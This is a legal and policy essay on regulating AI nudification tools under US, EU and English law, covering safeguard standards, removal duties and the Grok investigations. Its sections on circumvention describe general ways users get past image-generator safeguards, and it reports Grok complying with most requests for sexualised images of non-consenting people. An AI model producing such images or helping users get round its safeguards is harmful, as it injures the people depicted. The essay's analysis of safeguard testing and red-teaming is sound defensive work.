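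The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information. When a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and an AI system returns a nude, the company's software has generated the naked body, so that part of the picture is hard to describe as information that only the user provided.

The company could argue that the user chose the victim, supplied the photograph and asked for the nudity, while the system only followed instructions, but this argument is weak, especially for a dedicated nudification app. Courts have protected services that offer neutral tools, such as a blank text box. But in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Here the nudity makes the picture unlawful, and the company's model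 produced it.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said they do not think it protects generative AI. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch also suggested that AI output might fall outside it. The writers' later opinion and a judge's remark at a hearing do not settle the question, but both support the more natural reading of the text.

Section 230 gives stronger protection to a website that hosts other people's models. If a user uploads an add-on and someone else downloads it to make a fake nude, the host created neither the file nor the picture. The host could lose the protection if it trained the add-on itself or generated the picture on its own computers. A claim that a company designed a dangerous product may also avoid Section 230, because it concerns the company's own conduct rather than its role as a publisher. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit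 allowed such a claim over Snapchat's speed filter.

Even without Section 230, a ban on tools would have to comply with the First Amendment. Some American courts have treated computer source code as protected expression, and a publisher of model weights could argue that they are protected too. The comparison is imperfect because people can read source code to learn how a program works, but learn very little from reading the billions of numbers in a model's weights. A law limited to commercial services that produce unlawful images would be easier to defend than one prohibiting the publication of models.

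### Whether to ban tools or punish only misuse

A single nudification service can supply thousands of people who could not make a convincing fake themselves. Police would have to find each user separately, often without knowing that an image exists, while closing the service stops all of those users from making more images with it. The supplier also profits from the abuse and can often prevent it cheaply. The Revenge Porn Helpline, run by SWGfL, warned that offences aimed at creating and requesting images would leave gaps in the law's coverage of nudification apps. The case for supplier liability is strongest for dedicated apps, since the public loses little if they are banned and consenting adults have other ways to make intimate images.

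Those who would punish only misuse argue that responsibility belongs to the person who chose the victim. The same inpainting model can repair old photographs, edit films and make fake nudes, and its developer cannot know which use a customer intends. Liability for customers' choices would encourage developers to block lawful nude art, medical images and consensual sexual material. It could also discourage the release of open models that researchers and small companies depend on, while operators in countries that ignore the ban would continue.

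American copyright law offers a compromise. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders just because some buyers copied films illegally, since the machines had substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable for distributing software to promote infringement. The same approach would make the maker of a nudification app liable for the uses it promotes, while protecting the maker of an ordinary photo editor. It would also protect a company that never promotes fake nudes, even if it knows that its system constantly produces them.

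Baroness Kidron and Baroness Levitt disagreed about how the law should deal with that kind of company. Baroness Kidron compared it to a business that accidentally poisons children's food, which is still responsible even if it meant no harm. Baroness Levitt replied that the criminal law rarely punishes accidents and that regulation may be a better tool. Both have a point. Food companies must meet safety standards whatever their intentions, but not every failure should lead to prison.

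A legislature can therefore treat the two kinds of supplier differently. Criminal penalties suit people who make or sell a tool for producing non-consensual images, and the English test of how a reasonable person would understand the tool's use is a good way to identify them. The EU's combination of a safeguards test, fines and orders to correct the system suits general generators better. Publishers of general-purpose weights should have to test the model and clean its training data before release, because they have little control afterwards.

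## Judging a provider's safeguards when users get around them

The EU ban applies to a general image generator only if its safeguards are inadequate. In England, safeguards are the main defence for a company whose tool counts as a generator of intimate images. No safeguard stops every attempt, so both laws need a way to determine whether a provider did enough, but neither sets a numerical threshold.

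### Two standards and who has to prove them

The European Union's amendments to the AI Act require "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the prohibited material. Under Recital 12, a measure is reasonable if it suits the particular system. It is adequate if it matches the state of the art, roughly the best methods currently available, and "demonstrably" prevents the material or sufficiently reduces its likelihood.

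The recital is slightly more lenient than the article, because reducing a likelihood is easier than preventing an outcome. A court would probably read them together and accept some failures, since "reliably" does not mean "always". The word "demonstrably" may matter more in practice, because although an authority has to show that the safeguards were inadequate, a provider with no test results of its own will find it hard to rebut the authority's tests.

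The comparison with the state of the art also means the standard rises over time. A filter that is adequate today may be inadequate in two years, even if it still works just as well.

In England, section 66I(4), inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, sets the standard of "all reasonable steps" against non-consensual use. The supplier has to prove that it met this standard, normally on the balance of probabilities.

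The two tests can give different results for the same company. Suppose a service for adult performers checks the consent of everyone depicted and very rarely fails, but its managers rejected a cheap extra check that would have prevented some of the failures. An EU authority might accept the safeguards as adequate overall, but an English court could find that the extra check was a reasonable step. The company's defence would then fail, however good its record was.

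Timing could also cause difficulty in England, because a supplier commits the offence by supplying the tool. A company that adds checks after its first complaints may have no defence for the months before it added them. The Home Office's guidance on these sections is addressed to the police, and English suppliers have no official list of reasonable steps like the one in Recital 12.

### What each measure can stop

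Recital 12 lists measures that providers "could" use, so none is compulsory and a provider may choose others. The descriptions and limits in the table are general and depend on how well a provider carries out each measure.

| Measure in Recital 12 | How it works | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The developer removes sexual or abusive pictures from the training data | Weakens the model's ability to produce the material, even after someone downloads it | Pictures the cleaning overlooked, and anything a user adds by retraining |
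| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline prohibited requests | Plainly worded requests | Requests that hide their purpose |
| Safe prompt design and output controls | The provider adds standing instructions and limits what the system may return | Accidental nudity in reply to ordinary prompts | Users determined to get round the instructions |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | A separate program checks the text and any source picture before generation | Known wording and some risky uploads | Requests that look harmless |
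| Content classification and filtering | A program checks the finished picture | Explicit output, however the user asked for it | Borderline pictures, and whether the person consented |
| Usage restrictions | The provider forbids or disables certain uses | Whole categories of use, if the software enforces the restriction | Almost everything, if the restriction is only in the terms of use |
| Abuse detection | The provider looks for patterns across requests and accounts | Persistent users | A first success, and anything on a user's own computer |
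| Notice and action | People report misuse and the provider responds | Repetition of misuse that someone has reported | Images that the victim never learns about |

Checking the finished picture is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request. But a picture contains no evidence of consent, so in practice a provider of a general system must either build a process for collecting consent or refuse to make any realistic nudes from photographs of real people. Most providers will refuse because it is cheaper and does not require them to store sensitive records.

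Of the measures listed, only data cleaning and refusal training are built into the model, so normally only these remain when someone runs a downloaded model alone. A publisher can include a filter with the download, but users can remove it. All the other measures require someone to keep operating the service.

For providers that keep control of a system, such as website operators, Recital 12 suggests methods of tracking and reporting misuse, which must comply with EU privacy and data protection law. The recital does not specify how long a provider may keep prompts, which can reveal a lawful user's sexual interests. A provider could reduce the intrusion by keeping only refused or flagged requests, and only for a short, fixed period.

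### The rule on circumvention

A provider cannot escape the EU ban just by showing that users broke its rules. Under Recital 12, the provider has to plan before release for known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification". After release, it has to correct any circumvention that it observes or that others report, as far as is reasonable for that system.

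The regulation does not define a significant modification. The table gives the likely position for three broad categories of circumvention.

| Category | Does the user modify the system? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording a request | No | The provider has to anticipate it |
| Splitting a task into parts that look harmless | No | The provider has to anticipate it within its own service; less certain across several services |
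| Altering a downloaded model | Yes | Retraining is probably significant; switching off a filter probably is not |

Rewording a prompt is the clearest case of foreseeable circumvention, because typing a different prompt is an ordinary way to use the system. A provider whose filter recognises only a list of banned words cannot plausibly argue that the use of synonyms was unforeseeable.

When a user splits a task within one service, the operator can check the whole session and the final picture. If the user moves between services, each operator sees only part of the work. The ban applies to the system that generates or manipulates the prohibited material, so the provider of that system cannot blame the others. That provider may still be able to argue that it had no reasonable way of recognising the request.

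Recital 12 helps publishers of open weights a little by taking a system's "release and distribution strategy" into account. A publisher can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, but it can withdraw the faulty version, warn the sites that host it and fix the next one.

Misuse also becomes easier to foresee as knowledge of weaknesses spreads. When journalists or researchers reveal a weakness in one image generator, providers of similar systems should expect users to look for the same weakness in theirs. A provider is unlikely to breach the ban when someone first discovers a new weakness, but it may do so if it learns of the weakness and doesn't fix it.

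The regulation sets no deadline for corrections. A provider can often block a type of request within hours, while retraining a model may take weeks. The provider can switch off the affected feature in the meantime, and if it keeps a popular feature running through those weeks, it will struggle to show that it acted reasonably.

The recital and the article differ slightly on circumvention that needs significant modification. The recital's sentence on correcting circumvention does not exclude it, but under the article, the ban on general systems applies only if users can obtain the material without such modification. A publisher therefore probably doesn't breach the ban by failing to respond to misuse that depends on extensive retraining, though acting on a report of such misuse would still be wise.

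EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position paper by nine civil society organisations, argues that providers should not be liable merely because someone can "jailbreak" a general system (get past its safeguards) or adapt it for abuse. The final text is largely consistent with this position. A single bypass does not prove that the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, or that the safeguards were inadequate. Liability becomes much more likely when the same bypass keeps working and the provider knows about it.

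### What evaluations have measured

Evaluations of safeguards measure different things, and few measure exactly what the law requires.

*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports tests of Grok while it was in public use. In January 2026, after X had announced new restrictions, nine reporters gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of the first 55 requests and, in a second round later that month, with 29 of 43.

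The samples were small and the reporters chose the prompts themselves, so these figures do not measure how often Grok complied with users in general. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity, so many of the pictures would fall outside the EU ban. The comparison with other companies is more useful legally. Reuters gave the same prompts to systems from Google, OpenAI and Meta, and all refused. If competitors can refuse a request, a provider will find it difficult to argue that refusing is beyond the state of the art.

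Other studies test one component at a time. *ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model that checks images for sexual, violent and dangerous content. On Google's internal test set, the model caught roughly 90% of the sexually explicit images, and roughly 88% of the images it flagged as explicit were explicit. Newer classifiers may do better. A provider can make a classifier stricter, which catches more explicit images but blocks more innocent ones.

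That test measured whether pictures were explicit, not whether they showed an identifiable person or whether that person had agreed. Even a perfect score would therefore not show compliance with the ban on non-consensual material. The test would be more informative for a service that blocks all explicit output.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation by Text-to-Image Models* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) examines a proposed safeguard, which is to remove all pictures of children from the training data so that the model never learns to depict them. To test this lawfully, the researchers checked whether a model trained on the filtered data could still produce a harmless substitute, an image of a child wearing glasses.

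Detection software missed some children in the data, and the few remaining pictures let users produce the substitute with only a little more effort. The researchers concluded that this kind of filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps control of the model and none when it releases the weights, since users can retrain the model. Filtering also made the model worse at generating lawful pictures of children. The substitute may behave differently from the real material, but the result is a good reason not to accept data cleaning as a sufficient safeguard.

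An authority does not need a sophisticated test to judge the safeguards of many dedicated services. Most of the face-swap services in the audit that Mai and colleagues cite simply complied with requests.

### Whether 99.9% is reliable

A filter that blocks nearly all prohibited requests can still leave many victims. If users make 10 million such requests and the filter stops 99.9% of them, 10,000 get through, and each could produce a picture of a different person.

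A stricter filter usually blocks more lawful pictures too. The figures in the next table are invented for illustration and assume that users also make 1 billion lawful requests.

| Filter setting | Prohibited requests that get through | Lawful requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 99% of prohibited requests and 0.01% of lawful ones | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Stops 99.9% of prohibited requests and 0.1% of lawful ones | 10,000 | 1 million |
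| Stops 99.99% of prohibited requests and 1% of lawful ones | 1,000 | 10 million |

About one in eleven blocked requests is lawful at the filter's middle setting, and about half are lawful at the strictest. This might affect an illustrator working on a breastfeeding guide or an art student studying the nude. EDRi says a broad ban could harm consensual sexual expression, sex workers, and sexual and reproductive health information.

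Whether a system that fails 10,000 times out of 10 million is "reliable" depends partly on how the failures arise. If they are scattered and nobody can repeat them, the system probably passes, because the article requires a "reproducible" outcome. If they all come from one known gap, any user who learns of it can produce the material at will. The provider should close that gap, even though the system's overall success rate is the same in both cases.

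Providers also shouldn't be judged on a single percentage because some users keep trying. If every attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, a user who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the provider suspends the account after ten refused attempts, the chance falls to about 1%. Real attempts are not independent, because users learn from refusals, and a suspended user may open another account. Even so, a moderately good filter combined with account limits can protect people better than an excellent filter alone.

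A provider that combines filters should measure their combined success rate instead of calculating it from their separate rates. Two filters that each stop 99% of prohibited requests would together stop 99.99% only if their errors were unrelated, and a request that one filter misses is often hard for the other to catch.

Article 5 uses the same words for adult intimate material and for CSAM, but a stricter filter is easier to justify for CSAM because it burdens lawful users relatively little. For images of adults, a provider can refuse to undress people in uploaded photographs and still allow nudes of invented people, which avoids wrongly blocking many requests.

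Providers also have an incentive to block too much, because they may face a large fine if prohibited pictures get through but no penalty under the ban for refusing to generate lawful ones. Authorities could counter this by asking providers that present evidence about their safeguards to include how often they block lawful pictures as well as how often they let prohibited ones through.

### Testing without breaking the law

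A provider has to test its safeguards to show that they work, but testing whether they block CSAM can be a crime. If the safeguard fails, the tester has made an illegal image. In England, even a refused request could count as an attempt to make one. A provider may therefore know less about this risk than about almost any other.

A developer can avoid the problem by testing a prompt filter that is not connected to an image generator, so that no picture can result. It can also use a lawful substitute, as Cretu and colleagues did. But these methods do not show how the complete system behaves, and only an organisation with legal authority to hold real abuse material can measure a classifier's accuracy on it.

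The "without right" exception to the EU's ban on systems that generate CSAM takes its name from the 2011 child sexual abuse directive. The directive requires countries to criminalise conduct committed "without right", which leaves room for legitimate work. Recital 13 allows compliance testing, including red-teaming, the deliberate search for weaknesses in a system.

This gives less protection than it seems to, because the article makes the exception depend on national law, and a recital cannot create a defence that a member state's criminal code lacks. A company with testers in several member states has to check each one's law. Companies would be safer if every member state expressly authorised testing and set conditions for storing and deleting the results.

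The UK has chosen to authorise testing. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a "Technology Testing Defence" will let a minister permit relevant organisations to possess CSAM generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what a model can do to prevent future crime. Until that defence takes effect, a tester could try to rely on a defence in the Protection of Children Act 1978 for people who need to make an image to prevent or investigate crime. The tester would have to prove that making the image was necessary, which is a serious risk for an employee to take.

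Authorisation gives testers certainty and lets the government impose security rules. It also lets the government decide who can check a company's claims. If only developers and a few official bodies receive permission, independent researchers will have to trust the results those groups report.

US federal law protects companies that report CSAM and preserve it for investigators, but it has no general exception for generating it as a test. A person charged with possession has a defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. That helps someone who finds an image by accident, but not a team that runs thousands of tests. The defence for images made without a real child is also of limited use, because it does not cover identifiable children and a tester cannot always predict whom an image will resemble. Legislators may add exceptions, so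 a developer should check current federal and state law before starting.

Testing safeguards for adult images is much easier, because testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers. They should do so in the EU, because the prohibition on non-consensual adult material there has no "without right" exception. In England, a company that builds a nudification tool to test its own filters could rely on section 66J of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 if it proves that it built the tool to prevent crime. The same section protects people who assist Ofcom with its online safety work, so the regulator can hire outside experts.

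### The draft guidelines and the complaint that the standard is vague

The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban add to its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The comment period runs until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply for at least five weeks before they see a final version.

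Even the final version may not settle disputes. The European Commission describes the existing guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. A provider that follows the guidelines will have a good argument that it acted reasonably, but a court could still disagree.

The complaint about vagueness predates the final text. In March, Seck and Maier (2026) accepted in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* that no technical safeguard can fully prevent this material, and they welcomed that the proposals did not demand perfection. But they objected that the proposals gave too little detail about which measures would be enough, so providers could interpret "effective" differently. They wanted the law to require detailed explanations of how safeguards work and how effective they should be, in a form independent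 experts could verify.

Uncertainty about enforcement made this worse. In June, a national communications regulator told Soares that the practical arrangements, including the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, were "not yet fully defined". The final regulation gives clearer rules on who supervises which system. But several authorities will still apply the standard, and they may disagree about what is adequate.

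In Recital 14, the EU legislature argues that the ban is proportionate partly because providers of general systems need only take "reasonable and adequate" measures. On this view, the flexible wording protects providers, because a fixed success rate could be impossible for some systems and too easy for others. A fixed list of measures would also become outdated, and a provider could comply with it while its system kept producing fake nudes.

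The final text addresses part of Seck and Maier's criticism by listing possible measures and explaining what "adequate" means. It does not adopt their proposal for explanations that outsiders can verify. Without such explanations, a company can describe its safeguards as state of the art, and only the company and the authorities can check whether that is true.

The flexible standard is the better choice, but a provider facing a fine of up to 7% of its turnover needs to know what evidence an authority will expect. The Commission could describe that evidence in the final guidelines without setting a pass mark. It could list the tests that providers should run before release and after each major update, ask for the rates of both failures and wrongly blocked images, and give typical times for correcting a reported gap. A small company could then plan its compliance, and an authority could compare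 providers on the same evidence.

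## Removal duties, investigations and reach across borders

Someone who finds a fake nude of themselves online usually needs it removed long before a prosecution could finish. The United States and the United Kingdom have both chosen a 48-hour limit for removing a reported image. Regulators must also deal with services that produce such images in large numbers, as Grok did in the winter of 2025–26, and with suppliers they cannot easily find.

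### Making a request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The American removal duty has applied since May 2026. It covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly provide a forum for users' own content, as well as services that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It does not cover email providers, broadband providers or most services that choose their own content, such as a streaming site where viewers can only comment.

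Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a social network. Under the Act passed by the U.S. Congress, her written request must contain:

- her physical or electronic signature, or that of someone she has authorised to act for her;
- enough information for the platform to find the image, such as a link;
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform judge this;
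- contact details.

The Act does not require the person requesting removal to provide a police report or proof of identity, or to know who made the image. Once the platform receives a valid request, it must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours, including weekends. A request too vague for the platform to find the image is probably not valid, so the 48 hours would not start.

The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove any known identical copies. This helps if other users have reposted the same file, but a cropped or captioned version is arguably not identical. The person who made the fake may still have the source photograph and could generate a different picture in seconds, which the woman would have to report separately.

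The Federal Trade Commission can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation from a platform that does not "reasonably comply". That wording should give more protection to a platform that misses one deadline by accident than to one with no working process. Under the Act, the Commission can also take action against non-profit organisations, which it usually cannot do. The Act does not give the woman a right to sue the platform for missing the deadline, so enforcement depends on the Commission's priorities.

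### What a platform has to decide in two days

A moderator must determine whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows the person named in the request, and whether that person consented to its publication. The removal duty omits the criminal offence's other elements, such as harm and the absence of public concern. If a news account posts part of a fake nude of a senator to expose a smear campaign, the post may be lawful, but the senator could still demand its removal.

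American and English law also define intimacy differently. If the fake shows the woman in opaque lingerie, the American removal duty does not apply, but English law would treat the picture as intimate if it is lifelike. A platform operating in both countries could train moderators to apply both tests, but applying the wider one everywhere is cheaper. Obvious fakes pose a further problem for moderators, because the Act includes a realism test in the criminal offence but not in the removal duty.

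Consent is the hardest point, and in practice a platform will often rely on the signed statement.

### The fear of wrongful removal

Critics fear that people will use these requests against lawful images. A rival could sign a request in an adult performer's name and have her promotional pictures taken down. A politician could object to a genuine, newsworthy photograph.

American copyright law has a similar notice system, but it lets the user who posted the material send a counter-notice, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents material as infringing can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither rule. It also protects platforms from liability for removing material in good faith when unlawful publication is apparent from the circumstances, even if the image turns out to be lawful. Platforms therefore take on very little risk by removing an image that they could be penalized for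 leaving up.

Supporters of a short deadline reply that an intimate image can spread within hours and nobody can recall the copies, whereas a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake. This argument is persuasive in most cases involving private individuals, but less so when a mistaken removal costs a performer a week's income or takes down a news photograph just before an election.

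A counter-notice would address much of the criticism with little harm to victims, because the image could stay offline while the platform considered the reply. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already has something similar. It generally requires online platforms to give users reasons for a removal and requires most of them to handle complaints about it, though it sets no 48-hour limit.

### The British duty and hash matching

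The UK's 48-hour duty covers both search services and services where users share content, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). A search service must stop showing the reported image in its results, which helps when the website hosting the image is abroad and ignores requests. The American duty probably does not cover general search engines, because they do not mainly provide a forum for users' content.

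Ministers can also appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images and help providers decide whether they are intimate. If Ofcom formally finds that a provider has broken its duties and orders it to remove such images, the provider commits a crime if it does not comply. Some of these rules may not apply yet, because different parts of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 start at different times.

The same Act allows ministers to set up a register of intimate images. Providers could have to remove any image on it and prevent users from encountering it again, with penalties of up to £3 million. The register would normally rely on hash matching, in which software converts a known image into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. Changing one pixel completely changes a simple hash, but a perceptual hash is based on the picture's visual features, so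 it can still match after someone resizes or compresses the file.

The register could hold hashes instead of the pictures. StopNCII, a service run by SWGfL, already lets adults create a hash on their own device and send only the hash to participating platforms.

Ofcom proposed in 2025 that some services use hash matching for intimate images. On 9 September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes spreading.

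Hash matching works well against an image that people repost. It is less effective against generators, because each new fake of the same woman has a new hash and cannot be matched until someone reports it. A hash also does not show whether the person pictured consented. If a false report puts a performer's lawful picture on a national register, every participating service may block it, which would do much more damage than one platform's wrong decision. A register therefore needs a quick way to challenge an entry.

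### What Grok produced and how researchers counted it

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on X. In late December 2025, users began replying to other people's photographs with requests such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok posted the altered picture in the same conversation. A single reply could therefore create an image and publish it where the woman and her followers would see it. Most of the targets were women and girls. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that users also had Grok sexualise pictures of children.

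The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people presented as women. The figures show what kind of images people were getting that week, but not how many Grok made in total.

Estimates of the total vary. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, attributing the figure to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. On 22 January the CCDH published an estimate of three million sexualised images of women and children (LexisNexis, 2026). The CCDH classified a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result to the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in 11 days.

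The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the images appeared to show children. This estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could have made it about a fifth too high or too low. Vergnolle writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 CSAM images, but the evidence doesn't support that wording, because the number is an estimate rather than a minimum and a sexualised picture of someone who looks like a child does not always meet a legal definition of CSAM.

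The larger totals are not counts of illegal images either. The American, EU and English definitions of intimacy generally leave out opaque swimwear, so many of the Grok images that shocked people may have been lawful to create. A legislature that wants to cover such images must do so explicitly, for instance by prohibiting edits that remove someone's ordinary clothes without consent, whatever the edit shows underneath.

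### X's changes and the investigations

On 9 January X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. The restriction gave X payment details that could help identify offenders, but did not in itself prevent any image. By 15 January X said it had introduced measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom (2026).

X also announced that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to the law firm RPC's summary, *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. Blocking by location requires the company to interpret each country's definition, and users can disguise where they are. Grok still complied with most requests in the Reuters tests later in January, which suggests that the first changes were inadequate.

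Some governments acted against Grok without waiting for an investigation. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines announced a block on 16 January. All three restored access within weeks, after the company gave assurances. The blocks produced a quick response but also cut off everyone who used Grok for other purposes.

The main British and EU investigations have taken much longer.

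| Authority | Opened in 2026 | Main question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Did X meet its duties on illegal content? | Open, with no finding of a breach |
| European Commission | 26 January | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | Undecided |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | 3 February | Did X and xAI process personal data lawfully? | No published outcome |

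Ofcom's case at first also covered the protection of children from pornography. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, reports that some age-restricted pornography on X was available to accounts whose users had not proved their age. This problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it. Ofcom then dropped that part of the case for now, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue provisional findings and let the company respond before it can impose a fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

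The ICO (2026) is investigating both X and xAI over their use of personal data. Its investigation could cover bikini pictures that Ofcom might have to treat as lawful, because the case does not depend on whether a picture is intimate enough to fall under the criminal law.

The EU's case concerns how X manages risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Very large platforms must identify serious risks from their services and take steps to reduce them. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that X should have assessed all three versions of Grok because each is either part of X or a related system, though X might argue that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle's conclusion is convincing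 for the account that replied to users inside X, but less so for Grok's own website.

X received a €120 million fine under the DSA in December 2025. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* explains that the decision concerned deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, not these images.

Prosecutors in Paris also extended an existing investigation of X to cover the images, and California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. Vergnolle mentions unproven allegations that xAI trained Grok on CSAM and left out standard safeguards.

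Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban on nudification tools or only better enforcement of existing law. The criticism of enforcement is fair in Grok's case, since the DSA already applied and the Commission has not reached a decision in more than ten months. But the new ban also covers small nudification websites, which would never have had to write a risk report because the DSA's duties on systemic risk apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

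### Chatbots outside the UK's Online Safety Act

Ofcom could investigate the Grok account on X because users there share content with one another, but it could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. Ofcom (2026) acknowledged on 3 February that the Online Safety Act has limits when it comes to AI chatbots.

Osborne Clarke explains that a chatbot is outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases to produce its answers, and it does not generate pornographic content. A service that does generate pornography has to check users' ages, which protects young viewers but does little to protect the woman depicted.

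Two services using the same model can therefore have different duties. The operator of a service with a public gallery where users post their pictures must assess the risk of illegal images, but a service that returns each picture privately may have no such duty, even though a user can download the picture and post it elsewhere. The criminal offence of supplying a nudification tool could still apply, but it depends on what the tool is for and does not require the operator of an ordinary chatbot to assess the chatbot's risks.

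The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The government opened a seven-week consultation on using that power on 8 December 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation covers chatbots and image, video and audio generators, and closes on 26 January 2027. The government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Covered providers would have to assess the risk that their service will generate illegal material, and reduce it.

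Regulations are quicker to pass than a new Act, which helps when the technology changes every few months. But Parliament can normally only accept or reject them, so members who object to one definition cannot amend it. This matters because the scope is hard to define. A duty on every service that can produce an image would cover a greeting-card website, while a duty limited to chatbots would miss a nudification app with a single upload button. Neither duty would cover a model running on someone's own computer, because there is no service to regulate.

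### Reaching suppliers abroad

Britain's Online Safety Act can cover a service based anywhere if it has a significant number of UK users, and the EU's AI Act applies to providers elsewhere that put a system on the EU market. This is enough to put pressure on a company like X, which has offices, advertisers and a reputation to protect. An anonymous operator can ignore a fine, so authorities turn to the businesses that bring in its customers and handle its money.

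On 2 December 2026, the day the EU ban began to apply, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta for information about nudification apps on their services. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence, and how they stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing. The Commission sent them under the DSA because these companies mostly distribute or advertise the apps rather than provide them.

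Three US senators had put similar questions to Apple, Google and Meta two weeks earlier. Apple and Google prohibit nudification apps, but researchers found them widely available in both companies' stores, with more than $100 million in revenue, according to U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of 'Nudify' Apps* (2026). Some developers submit a harmless app for review and add the nudification feature in a later update. Others attract customers through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. To catch the first tactic, stores need to test updates. They also need to look for new accounts belonging to developers they have removed.

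If a service still does not comply, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with it, or internet providers to block it in the UK. The court must be satisfied that the order is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm. Cutting off payments is a suitable measure against commercial nudification services, which need paying customers, though some will move to cryptocurrency. Blocking stops casual visitors but not those who use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. Blocking a general service would also affect many lawful users, so a court should be slower to order it.

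### Fines and closures so far

The largest fines connected with these companies have mostly been for something other than synthetic images.

| Target and authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| X, European Commission, December 2025 | €120 million | Design, advertising and data access |
| AVS Group, Ofcom | £1 million | Inadequate age checks for pornography |
| Itai Tech, Ofcom, November 2025 | £50,000 | No age checks on a nudification website |
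| Briver, San Francisco settlement | $100,000 | Operating nudification websites |
| Anthony Rotondo, Australian court, September 2025 | A$343,500 | Posting deepfakes of women |

The older British rules fit the Itai Tech case awkwardly. Ofcom could fine the company for letting children use its nudification website, but the fine did not concern the women whose pictures adults uploaded.

Some services have withdrawn from a country rather than contest its regulator's demands. The company behind three nudification websites blocked Australian users in November 2025, after a formal warning from Australia's eSafety Commissioner. The sites had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia. That traffic probably fell sharply, but some visitors may have used a virtual private network or found another site.

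The history of MrDeepFakes, once one of the biggest sites for sexual deepfakes, is the best evidence that users move to another site when one closes. It opened in 2018 after Reddit closed a forum for the same material, and it grew much larger than the forum, with about 12 million monthly users by November 2023. The site blocked British visitors in April 2024, after the UK government proposed making it a crime to create such images. It closed altogether in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had stopped working with it.

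Tools also return under new names. In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company, alleging that it had repeatedly evaded Meta's checks to advertise nudification apps. A new website costs little to set up, especially with an open-weight model, and the operator can keep the same software and customers.

Closures can still reduce abuse. A service that moves has to regain its search ranking, payment provider and place in an app store, and some users will not follow it. A teenager who would tap an advertisement may not search for a replacement on an obscure forum. That matters because many targets are at school. In a 2024 survey cited in the senators' announcement, 15% of US public high school students knew of an AI-generated intimate image depicting someone at their school.

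A count of closed websites, such as the one from San Francisco's lawsuit, cannot measure the size of this effect. Regulators should estimate visits to all known nudification services, including sites that appear later, for several months before and after each action. They should publish these estimates along with app downloads and revenue.
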